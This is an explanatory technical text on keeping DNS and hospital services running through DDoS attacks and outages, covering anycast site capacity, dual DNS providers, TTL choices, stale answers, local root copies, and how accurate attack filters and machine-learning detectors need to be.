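Staff first need local copies of records, because they can't safely give medicines without knowing a patient's allergies and current drugs. Straw and colleagues report that doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory during some cyberattacks. Each ward should have a recent copy of its patients' drugs, allergies and results on a computer that works without an outside login. The plan has failed if the copy is days old or the login page won't load.

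The hospital's internal DNS must work when engineers disconnect the hospital from the internet. At least two resolvers on site should hold all the internal names, and no essential program should depend on an outside identity service. If a server still responds at its numerical address but programs can't find it by name, the internal DNS is at fault. A ten-minute test can miss problems, because stored answers and logins may take hours to expire. A hospital that passes a day-long test can disconnect itself safely during an attack, as Boston had prepared to do.

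In South Africa, clinicians who had lost their hospital's communication systems turned to Gmail and social media, but a wide DNS outage could make those unreachable too. As a fallback, a hospital needs some phones that don't rely on an internet service, radios for its emergency teams, and a printed list of numbers and channels. Signs that this fallback has failed include staff running between wards with messages and phones that light up but can't connect a call.

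Paper procedures work only if the forms are already printed, because networked printers can fail too, as they did in the CrowdStrike outage. Younger doctors who trained entirely on computers may find paper especially hard. Laboratory staff have reported more samples with wrong names or case numbers during cyberattacks, so a rise in mislabelled samples is a good early warning, as are unanswered test requests and conflicting drug charts for the same patient.

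Next, hospitals need agreements to divert patients that still work when an outage affects all of them. They should agree in advance which hospitals can still scan, operate and run blood tests without outside services, and how to tell ambulance crews by radio. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near hospitals under a month-long attack. Visits rose 15%, from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during it. More ambulances arrived, waits grew and more patients left without seeing a doctor. If these signs appear at the receiving hospital, diversion is only moving the problem. Diversion may be impossible in rural areas, where the next hospital can be more than 100 miles away.

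Drills test whether all of this works together. Singapore's Ministry of Health reports in *Average Number of Cyberattacks on Public Healthcare Institutions Annually* that the country's public healthcare sector held more than ten table-top exercises in five years. Participants in these exercises talk through their decisions, so they don't find out whether the phones work. A hospital should also disconnect its outside links at a quiet time, with a way to reconnect them immediately, and measure how long staff take to get an urgent blood result or reach the surgeon on call. If the night shift takes an hour to do what the day shift did in ten minutes, the plan probably depends on a few people who happened to be working that day.

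## Building a DNS service that survives an attack

Hospitals and businesses would need their emergency procedures less often if the DNS servers they rely on could withstand larger floods. Operators of authoritative servers decide how many sites to run and how much traffic each can take. Domain holders choose their DNS providers and TTLs, and resolver operators decide what their resolvers do when authoritative servers stop answering. They all have to decide before an attack, since many floods end within minutes.

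### Where to put the sites

*Considerations for Large Authoritative DNS Server Operators* (RFC 9199), by Moura, Hardaker and colleagues, summarises six research papers for TLDs and other large DNS services. It advises operators to use anycast for every one of a domain's authoritative servers. Resolvers send queries to all of them, although they favour the fastest. If one of four servers runs from a single site, distant users will sometimes get slow answers from it, and it will probably fail first in an attack. The Dutch TLD .nl replaced a mixture of anycast and single-site servers with four anycast servers in early 2018.

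A DNS service can be fast with few sites. In tests from more than 7,900 measuring devices, the C root had only eight sites but typically answered about as quickly as K with 33 and L with 144. Moura and colleagues conclude that good connections to local networks matter more for speed than the number of sites, and that 12 well-placed sites can be enough. More sites can still help in an attack, so an operator who judges a design by speed alone may build too few to withstand one.

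An attack can also overload one site of a DNS service even when the service's total capacity far exceeds the attack. Suppose an operator has 40 sites of 100 Gbps each, or 4 Tbps in all. A botnet sends 1 Tbps, and a fifth of it comes from the catchment of one site. That site receives 200 Gbps, twice its capacity, while the other 39 receive about 21 Gbps each. The overloaded site drops packets while more than three quarters of the service's total capacity is unused. Such an uneven attack is realistic, since 21% of the attack requests that Cloudflare blocked in the second quarter of 2026 came from Brazil.

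For each site i, let Cᵢ be its capacity, nᵢ its normal traffic and aᵢ the share of the attack that it receives. The largest attack the service can take without overloading any site is

A = min [(Cᵢ − nᵢ) / aᵢ]

where "min" means the lowest value among all the sites. If normal traffic is negligible, the busiest site gives 100 / 0.2 = 500 Gbps. The operator has paid for 4 Tbps, but this botnet can overload a site with an eighth of that.

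| What the operator changes | Total capacity | Busiest site in the 1 Tbps attack | Largest attack without overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 Tbps | 200 Gbps on a 100 Gbps link | 0.5 Tbps |
| Adds 40 sites outside the busy catchment | 8 Tbps | 200 Gbps on a 100 Gbps link | 0.5 Tbps |
| Adds two sites inside the busy catchment | 4.2 Tbps | 67 Gbps on a 100 Gbps link | 1.5 Tbps |
| Enlarges the busy site to 250 Gbps | 4.15 Tbps | 200 Gbps on a 250 Gbps link | 1.25 Tbps |
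| Moves three fifths of the busy site's traffic to four neighbours | 4 Tbps | 80 Gbps on a 100 Gbps link | 1.25 Tbps |

Adding two sites that share the overloaded site's traffic would triple the size of attack the service can withstand if routing split the traffic evenly, but it rarely does. Adding 40 sites elsewhere would double total capacity without relieving the overloaded site. Enlarging that site works only until a botnet with machines in another country overloads a different one. The operator could enlarge all 40 existing sites to 250 Gbps, but that would take 10 Tbps in total.

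The operator can redraw catchments without new equipment by changing how sites announce their shared address. Some networks in the busy catchment then send their traffic to neighbouring sites. Some users' queries travel further as a result, and routers may move more traffic than the operator intended.

An operator can predict the effect with a tool called Verfploeter. It sends a ping from the anycast address to each block of 256 addresses on the internet, and each reply arrives at the site whose catchment contains that block. Before the B root added a site in Miami, the tool predicted that 81.6% of the root's traffic would stay in Los Angeles, and the measured share was 81.4%.

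That prediction used a day of ordinary queries, but infected TV boxes may be in different places from ordinary users. An operator planning for attacks should therefore weight the map by the sources of past attack traffic. The tool also covers only IPv4, the older type of internet address, so an operator needs other measurements for IPv6.

### How much spare capacity is enough

Ordinary DNS traffic is tiny compared with a flood. All the root servers together receive about 1.6 million queries per second, or 1.1 Gbps at 85 bytes per query. A service with 4 Tbps of capacity would therefore need nearly all of it only during attacks, and the operator would pay for links that stay almost empty for years.

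A common mistake is to buy bandwidth without enough servers behind it. A 100 Gbps link can deliver 147 million queries of 85 bytes per second. If the servers at a site can answer only 20 million, a query flood of 13.6 Gbps would overload them. Faster servers would help only a little. A full reply is almost six times as large as a query, so about 17 Gbps of queries would fill the outgoing link unless the servers suppressed some replies.

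The formula should use the smallest of these limits. If a site with a limit of 13.6 Gbps receives a fifth of the attack, the 4 Tbps service can withstand a query flood of only 68 Gbps before that site is overloaded, which is less than 2% of the advertised capacity. Customers can therefore learn very little from total bandwidth alone about how well the service would cope.

Even if the record flood of 31.4 Tbps were spread equally across the 40 sites, each would receive 785 Gbps. Each site has a capacity of only 100 Gbps, so no rearrangement of them could absorb the flood. An operator of this size would need outside help with filtering, or customers who can manage without its service for a while.

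### What customers of Dyn and NS1 did

The Root Server Operators credit the root's survival in December 2025 partly to its independent operators and varied systems. A domain holder can copy this on a small scale by hiring two DNS providers. If one fails, resolvers can get the answers from the other.

Two attacks in 2016 gave many companies a reason to try it. They hit the managed DNS provider NS1 on 16 May and Dyn in October. Abhishta, van Rijswijk-Deij and Nieuwenhuis (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of a Successful DDoS Attack on the Customer Behaviour*, tracked all .com, .net and .org domains that used either company. They compared daily changes over the 200 days before each attack with those over the 20 days after it.

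| Average number of domains per day | Dyn, before | Dyn, after | NS1, before | NS1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had only this provider and added another | 3.8 | 114 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Had only this provider and left it | 67 | 213 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Net change in domains with only this provider | +127 | −128 | +6.8 | +1.4 |
| Net change in domains that also used another | +0.07 | +118 | +0.07 | +2 |

The number of Dyn customers adding a provider each day rose to thirty times what it was before. All the changes in the table for Dyn and NS1 are statistically significant, except NS1's in the last row. Most of the domains that added a provider during the 20 days still had two at the end.

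Over 20 days, 114 domains a day comes to about 2,300. Haq and colleagues later counted 1,361, but they covered only the roughly 63% of Dyn's customers that they could sort by type of business. Scaled up to all customers, their count is almost 2,200, so the two studies agree well. Either number is less than 2% of the roughly 168,000 customer domains Dyn had in the later study.

About 3.5% of the domains that relied on Dyn alone reacted to the attack, against 0.3% of those that already had a second provider. Customers with two providers had probably stayed reachable and had little reason to change anything. Of the domains that left, 96.7% at Dyn and 63.5% at NS1 had used no other provider. The reaction rates are a fairer comparison than the Dyn figure, because about 84% of the customers in the later study had no other provider anyway.

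The number of domains using Dyn began to rise again a day after the attack, and Abhishta and colleagues think that some of the customers that had left returned to Dyn while also using a second provider.

Haq and colleagues found that even among the million most popular websites, only 14.3% of Dyn customers reacted. News sites often added a provider, while gambling sites more often left Dyn. Nearly 9% of the domains that a security company had classed as malicious added a provider, compared with about 1% of low-risk domains.

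### Why few organisations keep two

Neither Abhishta and colleagues nor Haq and colleagues asked customers for their reasons. Both groups suggest that a second provider may cost more. Abhishta's group adds that it makes the DNS a bit harder to manage, and Haq's group thinks cached answers may have kept some domains reachable during the outage.

Cost alone could explain much of this. The shop in the earlier example earns $20,000 an hour, permanently loses 20% of the sales it misses during an outage and spends $10,000 on recovery. Five and a half hours without DNS would cost it $32,000. If it expects one such outage every ten years, that averages $3,200 a year, and a second DNS contract plus the staff time to run it could easily cost more. The result would be very different for a hospital's records or a payment firm that thousands of shops rely on.

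After the May attack, the managed DNS provider NS1 recommended that anyone for whom the DNS is critical consider using more than one managed DNS network. NS1 believed that the attackers had been targeting the company itself, not any particular customer.

A second provider helps most in that situation. Abhishta and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that DDoS attacks would disable two managed providers at once, which is reasonable when attackers choose a provider for reasons unrelated to a particular customer. But attackers who want to disable one company can look up both of its providers in the DNS and flood them at the same time. A botnet as powerful as Aisuru could send 15 Tbps to each.

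### Making two providers work as one

Suppose two providers are each down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about half a minute a year. If 5% of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that affects them both, their shared downtime rises to about 26 minutes a year. Finding shared causes is therefore more useful than comparing small differences in the providers' promised reliability.

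The domain holder first has to keep the records identical at both providers, usually by editing them on one primary server from which both providers copy them automatically. Septiadi and colleagues recommend letting only the domain's authoritative servers reach the primary, so that attackers can't flood it directly. If the primary stays down too long, the copies on the authoritative servers expire.

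Automatic copying can fail if a domain uses special features, such as a provider's own method of sending visitors to the nearest data centre. The domain holder must then enter every change separately at each provider. If the domain moves to a new web server and one update fails, some visitors will still go to the old one, depending on which provider their resolver asked. Staff may find the fault hard to reproduce, so a program should regularly compare the answers from every server.

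DNSSEC makes it harder to use more than one DNS provider. *Multi-Signer DNSSEC Models*, by Huque, Aras and colleagues, addresses this problem. A domain publishes public keys that resolvers use to check the signatures on its records. If providers A and B each sign the records with their own keys, a resolver may get the list of keys from A and the website's address from B. If A's list doesn't include B's key, the resolver will reject a correct answer. Each provider must therefore publish the other's public signing key as well as its own, and must receive any new key before the other starts using it.

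In a simpler arrangement, one party signs everything and both providers serve copies. This avoids exchanging keys, but the signer becomes a shared point of failure. If it stops working for long enough, the signatures expire at both providers.

Servers with different names may also share a network. Dyn gave customers four server names, divided into two groups that were supposed to fail independently. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes found that the servers within each group shared routes and connections to other networks, so they also shared congestion during the attack. The four names therefore gave customers at most two independent sets of servers, and the attack affected 17 of Dyn's 20 data centres. Before signing with a second provider, a domain holder should find out which networks carry each provider's traffic and whether both rent capacity from the same company.

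The domain holder's own software can also be a shared cause of failure. If one program updates both providers, a fault in it can delete the same record from both within seconds. Updating one provider and checking its answers before updating the other limits the damage, although the records will differ for a few minutes.

### Long or short TTLs

Domain holders get conflicting advice about TTLs because a stored answer can help or harm, depending on what has failed. With a TTL of four hours, about three quarters of stored answers remain in use after one hour. If the domain's DNS servers are down, users with those answers can still reach the website. But if the web server has failed and the domain holder has moved the site to a new address, the same users keep trying the old one.

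Whether a long or short cache time (TTL) is better depends on which failure is more likely and how quickly the company can otherwise respond. Moura and colleagues recommend a TTL of at least an hour for most domains, and ideally 4, 8 or 24 hours. Companies that use the DNS to balance load or to redirect traffic to a DDoS filtering service may need five minutes, though 15 minutes is often short enough.

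The need to redirect traffic causes the hardest conflict. Nobody knows when an attack will come, so the TTL has to be short all the time. But if the attackers flood the company's DNS servers instead of its website, most stored answers will then expire within minutes. A company can avoid the problem by permanently sending all its traffic through the filtering service, so its address doesn't need to change in an emergency, but it then pays for filtering even when there is no attack.

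Planned changes don't require a permanently short TTL. If the normal value is 24 hours, staff can lower it a day ahead to five minutes, make the change, and then raise it again.

Long TTLs also help when there is no attack. When the operator of Uruguay's TLD, .uy, raised its TTL from five minutes to a day, the median response time fell from 28.7 to 8 milliseconds, because resolvers could answer more queries from their caches. Authoritative servers also receive fewer queries, which lowers the bill at providers that charge by the query.

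A domain can use different TTLs for different records. A long TTL on its list of authoritative servers helps users through an outage at the TLD. It doesn't help if the authoritative servers fail, because a resolver can't get an answer from them even if it knows where they are. The website's address record needs a long TTL to cover that case.

The domain holder doesn't fully control how long resolvers keep the list of servers, since the TLD publishes a copy with its own TTL. About 10% of resolvers use the TLD's copy, according to Moura and colleagues. A company that changes providers should therefore keep the old servers running until the longer of the two TTLs has passed. Waiting for an attack before adding a second provider is risky for the same reason, because many resolvers will keep using a list that contains only the failed one.

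### Using expired answers

Resolver operators can reduce the conflict by keeping old answers for emergencies. Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, in *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency*, published as RFC 8767, justify this with the saying that "stale bread is better than no bread". Their example method works as follows:

1. A user asks for a name, and the resolver has only an expired answer. It queries the authoritative servers as usual.
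2. If it has no complete answer after 1.8 seconds, it sends the user the expired one with a new TTL of 30 seconds. It keeps trying to get a fresh answer in the background.
3. If the attempt fails, the resolver waits 30 seconds before trying again. Anyone who asks for the name in the meantime gets the expired answer immediately.
4. The resolver deletes the answer between one and three days after it expired.

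During the attack on Dyn, a resolver using this method could have kept names with five-minute TTLs working, as long as somebody had looked them up within the past day and the answers were still in its cache. The CDN company Akamai has used the method since 2011. Lawrence and colleagues report that it prevented failures that would have become major incidents, but they give no figures. Several widely used resolver programs support it, though operators may have to switch it on.

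The method is particularly useful when a TLD fails. If a resolver has kept the expired addresses of example.org's authoritative servers, it can still query those servers while the .org servers are down. It can then resolve any name under example.org, including names its users have never requested.

Expired answers don't help with names that a resolver has never looked up or with records whose TTL is zero, which resolvers may not store at all. They also don't help when a working server returns a wrong answer, as in the AWS fault.

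Using old DNS answers during an outage is risky if an address changed shortly beforehand, because the old one may no longer work or may now belong to somebody else. DNSSEC signatures can also expire, and software that checks them will then reject the answer. Most users who receive old answers would otherwise have had none, since the resolver uses them only when it can't get new ones. The exception is when a resolver gives up too early on servers that are merely slow, so the waiting time matters.

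Domain holders can't rely on this as a substitute for a sensible TTL, because they don't control other people's resolvers. A hospital or company that runs its own resolver can decide whether to use it, and for most of them it is probably the cheapest improvement available.

### Keeping a copy of the root

A resolver operator can also download the complete root zone, the small database that lists every TLD and its servers. *Running a Root Server Local to a Resolver* (Kumari and Hoffman, 2020, RFC 8806) describes this method. The resolver then uses its own copy instead of querying the root servers, so a flood against them no longer affects it, and outsiders can't watch its queries to the root. Lookups will hardly be faster, because the resolver usually has the TLDs its users need in its cache already.

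For the same reason, the copy gives users little protection in a ten-minute attack on the root. It helps more as an outage approaches two days, the time resolvers normally store root answers, and it helps most with rarely used TLDs. It does not help if attackers disable .com, a managed DNS provider or a company's own servers.

The main danger is that the resolver stops updating its copy of the root zone without anyone noticing. If a TLD replaces all its servers within a couple of days, a resolver with an outdated copy could send users to servers that no longer exist, and every name under that TLD would fail to resolve. Kumari and Hoffman call the possible results "disastrous" and recommend an automatic check, which is simple because the root zone's serial number changes every day. A resolver whose copy has expired must go back to querying the root servers.

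*Populating resolvers with the root zone* (Kumari, Hardaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these rules. The draft, still a candidate for adoption by the internet engineers' DNS working group in November 2026, recommends that resolver software keep a copy of the root zone by default. It also requires the resolver to check a digital fingerprint of the whole file before using it, so that nobody can slip in a false record. Resolvers could download the file through CDNs, which would let them update it even during an attack on the root servers.

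Some researchers object that they would lose data, since they study the DNS partly through the queries that arrive at the root. Kumari and colleagues accept this but point out that the data are already incomplete because many resolvers keep local copies. The loss seems acceptable if the method makes the root a less useful target.

### Testing the design

An operator can test its service by removing one part at a time and checking whether the rest takes over, since it can't safely send a terabit per second at its own servers. The limits in the table are examples, and a hospital may need stricter ones.

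| Test | Measurements | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the busiest anycast site | Failed lookups from outside networks; load at every remaining site | No more than 0.1% extra failures; no site above half its capacity; traffic moves within five percentage points of the prediction |
| Loss of one DNS provider | Success, speed and signatures for every name the service needs | Every name resolves correctly within two seconds, whichever provider is missing |
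| Loss of the automation | Time to publish an urgent change by hand; remaining life of signatures and server copies | Correct answers from all servers within 30 minutes; at least three days left before anything expires |

To test the loss of a site, the operator withdraws it at a quiet hour and watches where its traffic goes. Ordinary traffic is too light to show what would happen in an attack, so the operator should put the new catchments into the capacity formula. In the 40-site example, if all the busy site's traffic moved to one neighbour, that neighbour would receive 22% of any attack from the same botnet. The largest attack the service could absorb without overload would then fall from 500 to about 450 Gbps.

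A domain holder can test the loss of a provider without disturbing customers. Staff set up a separate resolver, block its access to all of one provider's servers and empty its cache, because stored answers would hide failures. They then look up every name on their dependency map with DNSSEC checking on, and repeat the test with the other provider blocked. They should also publish a harmless change through the remaining provider, to check that its login page doesn't depend on the blocked one.

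Staff can use the same resolver to test whether it serves expired answers. They fill its cache, block the authoritative servers, and wait for the TTLs to expire. Names it has already looked up should still resolve, while new ones should fail. If it keeps a copy of the root zone, they can also block the root servers and check that it still finds a TLD it hasn't used before.

In the third test, staff stop the programs that publish and sign the DNS records. The authoritative servers should keep answering, and someone on the night shift should be able to change a record by hand at both providers. Staff should then restart the programs and submit an empty address record for a test name. The software passes if it rejects the record, or if it stops after publishing it at the first provider and alerts someone.

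## Detecting and filtering an attack while it runs

An operator whose servers are overloaded has to separate hostile queries from genuine ones. If the attack lasts only 35 seconds, software has to do this without human help. If an alert reaches someone after ten seconds, that person has 25 seconds to read it, look at the traffic, choose a response and apply it. A response that changes internet routes may take another five minutes to work.

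Most of the attacks that Cloudflare blocks end within ten minutes, so even a quick engineer has little time to respond. Few attacks last a minute or less, but NETSCOUT found that their share rose from 1.6% in the second half of 2025 to 3.1% in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare warns that even a short burst can leave unstable routes and failing applications that take hours or days to recover.

### From the first abnormal second

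Yoachimik (2025), in *Defending the Internet*, describes how Cloudflare's software stopped a 45-second, 7.3 Tbps attack on a hosting company without human help:

1. Servers in 477 data centres copied a sample of the arriving packets for analysis.
2. A program looked for features that suspicious packets had in common and wrote several alternative descriptions of them, called fingerprints.
3. It counted how many packets matched each fingerprint, looking for one that caught the attack and spared genuine traffic.
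4. Once the matches passed a threshold, the servers began to drop matching packets. The threshold is there to prevent false alarms.
5. When the attack ended, the rule expired automatically.

Yoachimik doesn't report how much genuine traffic the rule dropped. An operator can check for such losses by sending test queries from outside networks and counting the answers. If the server's load falls but the test queries still fail, the filter is probably blocking genuine users too.

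A DNS operator should look for overload rather than unusual traffic, which may be harmless. In June 2026, a software update doubled queries to the root servers for a week. A detector that treated every doubling as an attack would have dropped genuine queries for days.

Classifying an attack matters because the wrong filter can harm bystanders. CircleID (2015) published a visualisation of traffic reaching the A root during the November 2015 attack, which showed that the sender addresses were forged. An operator who blocks a forged address cuts off its real owner and leaves the attacker free to use another.

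It is also hard to know when to remove a filter. While the filter works, the server's load looks normal even if the attack continues, so the operator has to watch how much traffic the filter blocks. Attackers may return, as they did two and a half hours after the first wave against Dyn, so the operator should keep the filter ready for reuse.

### How accurate a filter has to be

Let G be the number of genuine queries per second, H the number of hostile ones, and C the number the servers can answer. If a filter removes a share f of the genuine queries and a share d of the hostile ones, the service holds when

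G × (1 − f) + H × (1 − d) ≤ C

Suppose a service receives 1 million genuine and 50 million hostile queries per second and can answer 2 million.

| Hostile removed | Genuine removed | Queries left per second | Genuine queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 51 million | 4% |
| 95% | 1% | 3.49 million | 57% |
| 98% | 1% | 1.99 million | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.49 million | 99% |

The last column assumes that an overloaded server drops queries at random. The 95% filter fails because it lets through five times as many hostile queries as the 99% filter. It is still much better than no filter, since a resolver that retries has a fair chance of getting an answer. The 99% filter would also fail if the attack slightly more than doubled, so its margin is smaller than it seems.

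The filter must also receive all 51 million queries before it can sort them. At 85 bytes each, they take up about 35 Gbps. A 10 Gbps link would drop most genuine queries before they reached the filter, so somebody further up the network would have to do the filtering.

The 1% of genuine queries that the filter removes may not be spread evenly. If the filter drops queries at random, a resolver can retry. If it blocks particular senders, every query from a blocked resolver fails, and all of that resolver's users lose the service.

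### Combining filters on root traffic

Rizvi, Mirkovic and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses*, built a system that chooses among four filters.

| Filter blocks | Useful against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Names that suddenly become common | Floods that repeat a name or part of one | Floods of varied names |
| Senders the server hadn't heard from before | Newly recruited machines, randomly forged addresses | Floods through known resolvers |
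| Known senders whose packets have travelled an unusual number of network hops | Forged addresses of known resolvers | Genuine addresses |
| Resolvers that send far more than they recently did | Known resolvers that suddenly send a flood | Senders that stay close to their usual rate |

The system monitors the server's processor, memory and links. When one of them nears its limit, the system estimates how each filter would affect a sample of the traffic. If any single filter can bring the load down to 2.5 times the normal average, the system uses the one that harms the fewest genuine queries. Otherwise it combines filters. It repeats the assessment about once a second, so it can change filters when the attack changes.

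Combining filters helps most when they make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 10% of hostile queries independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same 10%, the second filter adds nothing. Each filter may also remove some genuine queries, so running them all constantly would cause unnecessary harm.

The researchers replayed recordings of ten attacks on the B root between 2015 and 2021. The filter for unknown senders controlled the load almost perfectly in several attacks but had almost no effect on three in 2017, each of which came from about 50,000 resolvers using their real addresses. The filter for common names worked well on those three but was useless against malformed packets in 2019 and 2021.

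The full system kept the load acceptable at least 93% of the time at every site, removed no more than 1.7% of genuine queries, and chose its filters in one to three seconds. When the researchers removed the filter for common names, to imitate an attacker who varies them, the system still kept the load acceptable at least 92.3% of the time and removed at most 2% of genuine queries. In a test with an artificial attack that changed its method several times, the system took up to four seconds to respond to a change and kept the load acceptable 99.1% of the time.

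These results are impressive, but the researchers gave the simulation each attack's start and end times, so the one to three seconds don't include the time it takes to detect an attack. They simulated only the first ten minutes of the longer attacks.

The recordings also contain only traffic that reached the B root. *Anycast Agility* (Rizvi, Bertholdo and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in November 2015 this was about 6% of the queries sent to it. Filters at the server could have reduced its load, but they couldn't have recovered genuine queries already lost on the way.

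### Attacks that look like ordinary users

Help Net Security explains that residential proxies make lists of hostile addresses unreliable because the addresses behind the traffic keep changing. An address that sent attack traffic may belong to an innocent household a few hours later. The 7.3 Tbps attack came from 122,145 addresses in 161 countries, with an average of about 27,000 active each second.

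A list of known genuine senders is more useful for the DNS than for a website. An authoritative server normally receives queries from resolvers, so during an emergency it can refuse most queries that come straight from hijacked TV boxes without cutting off many real users. But if the boxes send their queries through their internet providers' resolvers, the queries reach the server from the same senders as on any other day. Blocking one of those resolvers would cut off every customer who uses it.

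A limit on how much each address may send can also restrict the wrong senders. Suppose the 50 million hostile queries per second in the example come from a million addresses, each sending 50 per second. A limit of 100 per second per address would stop none of them but would restrict busy resolvers, some of which send the root thousands of queries per second. Rizvi and colleagues therefore compare each resolver with its own past behaviour. Many DNS servers can also limit their replies. This saves outgoing bandwidth and helps against a few misbehaving senders, but does little against a large, widely spread botnet.

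Attackers can also spread traffic over many target addresses, which defenders call carpet bombing. If a detector raises an alarm at 1 Gbps per address, an attacker can send 0.5 Gbps to each of 1,000 addresses without setting it off, even though the total is 500 Gbps. The operator needs a second detector that adds up the traffic on each shared link. Carpet bombing made up 4.54% of the attacks that NETSCOUT recorded in the first half of 2026.

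Coordinated behaviour is harder for attackers to hide than addresses. Help Net Security suggests looking for sources that contact the same destination, change their traffic rates together or repeat the same protocol patterns. When viewers all open a website after a television appeal, they also contact one destination and arrive together, so an operator shouldn't block senders based on those two signs alone.

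### Moving traffic between anycast sites

When one anycast site is overloaded and others have room, its operator can move some of the traffic. The difficulty is knowing how much to move, because packets that are lost on the way don't appear in the site's own measurements. *Anycast Agility* solves this with traffic whose normal volume the operator knows, such as test queries from measuring devices:

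estimated attack traffic = traffic received × (test queries normally received / test queries received now)

The B root normally received about 33 of these test queries per second, but during the November 2015 attack only 1.85 per second arrived. It was receiving 370,000 queries per second in all, and scaling that up by the same ratio gives an estimate of 6.6 million. Other root operators reported 5.1 million, so the estimate was 30% too high but much closer than the B root's own count.

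The operator then consults a playbook, a table prepared in advance that shows where traffic goes after each possible routing change. Rizvi and colleagues built one for test sites in Amsterdam, Boston and Belo Horizonte. Amsterdam normally received traffic from about 68% of the internet's address blocks. Making the route to Amsterdam look one step longer cut its share to 37%, and two further steps cut it to 29% and then 16%. The share never fell much below 16%, because some networks could reach only Amsterdam.

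The first step moved almost a third of the traffic, so this method gives only coarse control. Announcing the address through only some of a site's neighbouring networks gives finer control, but not every site supports it. Both methods move traffic to another site, and the playbook helps the operator avoid overloading it. If the attack exceeds the service's total capacity, the operator can direct much of it to a few sites to protect users of the others.

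The researchers tested the method by replaying real attacks in a simulation. In one, the Amsterdam site received 100,000 packets per second but could handle only 60,000. A routing change spread the load, and after five minutes no site was overloaded. In another, the first burst ended after 90 seconds, before the new routes had settled. They were still in place when a different botnet attacked about 15 minutes later, and they kept the Amsterdam site from being overloaded.

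A playbook has to be kept up to date. Over four months, the sites' normal shares changed by up to about five percentage points, and Rizvi and colleagues expect operators to repeat the measurements every week or month. *Anycast Performance in Context* (2026) gives a reason to repeat them. Catchments depend partly on other networks' routing decisions, which are influenced by those networks' business agreements and traffic management, among other things.

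Operators may have little time to use a playbook. The root attack of December 2025 lasted ten minutes, and a change begun in the first minute would have taken effect when more than half of the attack was over. Two root identities lost about 30% of their availability, and another two about 15%, according to Root Server Operators' *IETF125 Virtual Public Agenda*. The operators whom Rizvi and colleagues consulted liked the idea of automatic responses, but all of them expected people to supervise the system at first.

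### Cleaning centres and dropping all traffic

A cleaning centre receives traffic on behalf of the target, filters out the attack and forwards the rest. *United We Stand*, by Wagner, Kopp and colleagues, describes centres at internet exchange points, where many networks hand traffic to each other. Centres there can remove attack traffic before it fills the target's own link. Switching to a centre only during an attack may come too late to help. Permanent cleaning costs more, and *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) notes that cleaning adds delay.

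The root operators can't simply move their service behind a cleaning centre, because resolvers expect to find the root at fixed addresses. Many operators of country-code TLDs prefer not to use one because they value national autonomy. NETSCOUT recommends that internet providers filter at the edges of their networks and that companies also filter close to their own servers, with cloud services to take the overflow. Companies shouldn't assume that their provider will do this, since providers filtered only 23% of the attacks NETSCOUT observed in the first half of 2026.

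As a last resort, a network can ask its neighbours to drop all traffic to the address under attack, a method called blackholing. DE-CIX, a company that runs internet exchanges, describes it as simple and cheap but notes that it takes the target offline. That is what the attacker wanted, but blackholing can still be the right choice if a flood against one customer is filling a link that thousands of others share, or if a domain has three other DNS servers that still work.

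Blackholing may not even stop the flood. In an example from DE-CIX (2018), it reduced an attack only from 800 to 600 Mbps. Of the 38 networks sending attack traffic before the blackholing request, 26 continued afterwards.

| Response | Best used when | Time to take effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb the traffic | Every site has enough capacity | None | Expensive spare capacity |
| Move it between sites | Some sites have room and the attack lasts | About five minutes | Can overload another site |
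| Accept only known senders | Attackers use new or forged addresses | Seconds, with a recent list | Blocks new resolvers |
| Limit rates | A few senders cause most of the load | Seconds | Can block busy resolvers |
| Use a cleaning centre | The flood would fill the target's link | None if permanent, otherwise minutes | Cost, delay, dependence on the centre |
| Drop everything to one address | Other services are in danger | Depends on neighbouring networks | Takes the address offline |

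### Machine learning on old data and real traffic

Machine-learning detectors learn from examples to separate attacks from normal traffic, and many score above 99% on public datasets. Tests on traffic from other sources give much worse results. The table applies some of these results to the filter example, where 1 million genuine and 50 million hostile queries arrive each second and capacity is 2 million.

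| Detector and test | Attack traffic caught | Genuine traffic blocked | Queries left per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial immune network, recorded traffic from 2007–08 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 1.93 million |
| Same detector, university traffic and simulated attacks | 92.3% | 8.3% | 4.77 million |
| Random forest, familiar kinds of attack | 100% | 1% | 0.99 million |
| Same method, unfamiliar kinds of attack | 76.2% | 1% | 12.9 million |

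The first two rows come from *Adaptive Artificial Immune Networks for Mitigating DoS flooding Attacks* (2024), and the others from Zaro's *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). Zaro trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on five kinds of attack, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this for each kind. The attacks included password guessing as well as floods, and the detectors classified whole connections. The last column is therefore only a rough guide to the DNS, but it does show how quickly a lower score leads to an overload.

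The old datasets make detection look easier than it is. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicate packets, wrong labels and other errors in CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular datasets. Newer data can have similar problems. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that addresses and timestamps gave away the attacks in a modern dataset of traffic from household-type devices. A model can score very well by learning that everything from a certain address is an attack, but that rule is useless on another network.

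*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. A random forest that had scored between 95% and 99.8% on its own dataset fell below 40% on the other, partly because the two datasets had only seven features in common. A simpler method kept 78% accuracy when trained on one of the datasets but not the other, and its detailed scores imply that it labelled virtually everything as an attack. It looked accurate only because about 78% of the test data were attacks. Used as a filter, it would have blocked nearly every genuine user.

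Even within one dataset, the result can depend on how researchers divide the data. *XAI-SDN* (2026) reports that its detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of genuine traffic in the main test, but an average of 5.77% over ten random divisions. At a million genuine queries per second, those rates would mean losing about 500 and 58,000 queries each second, respectively.

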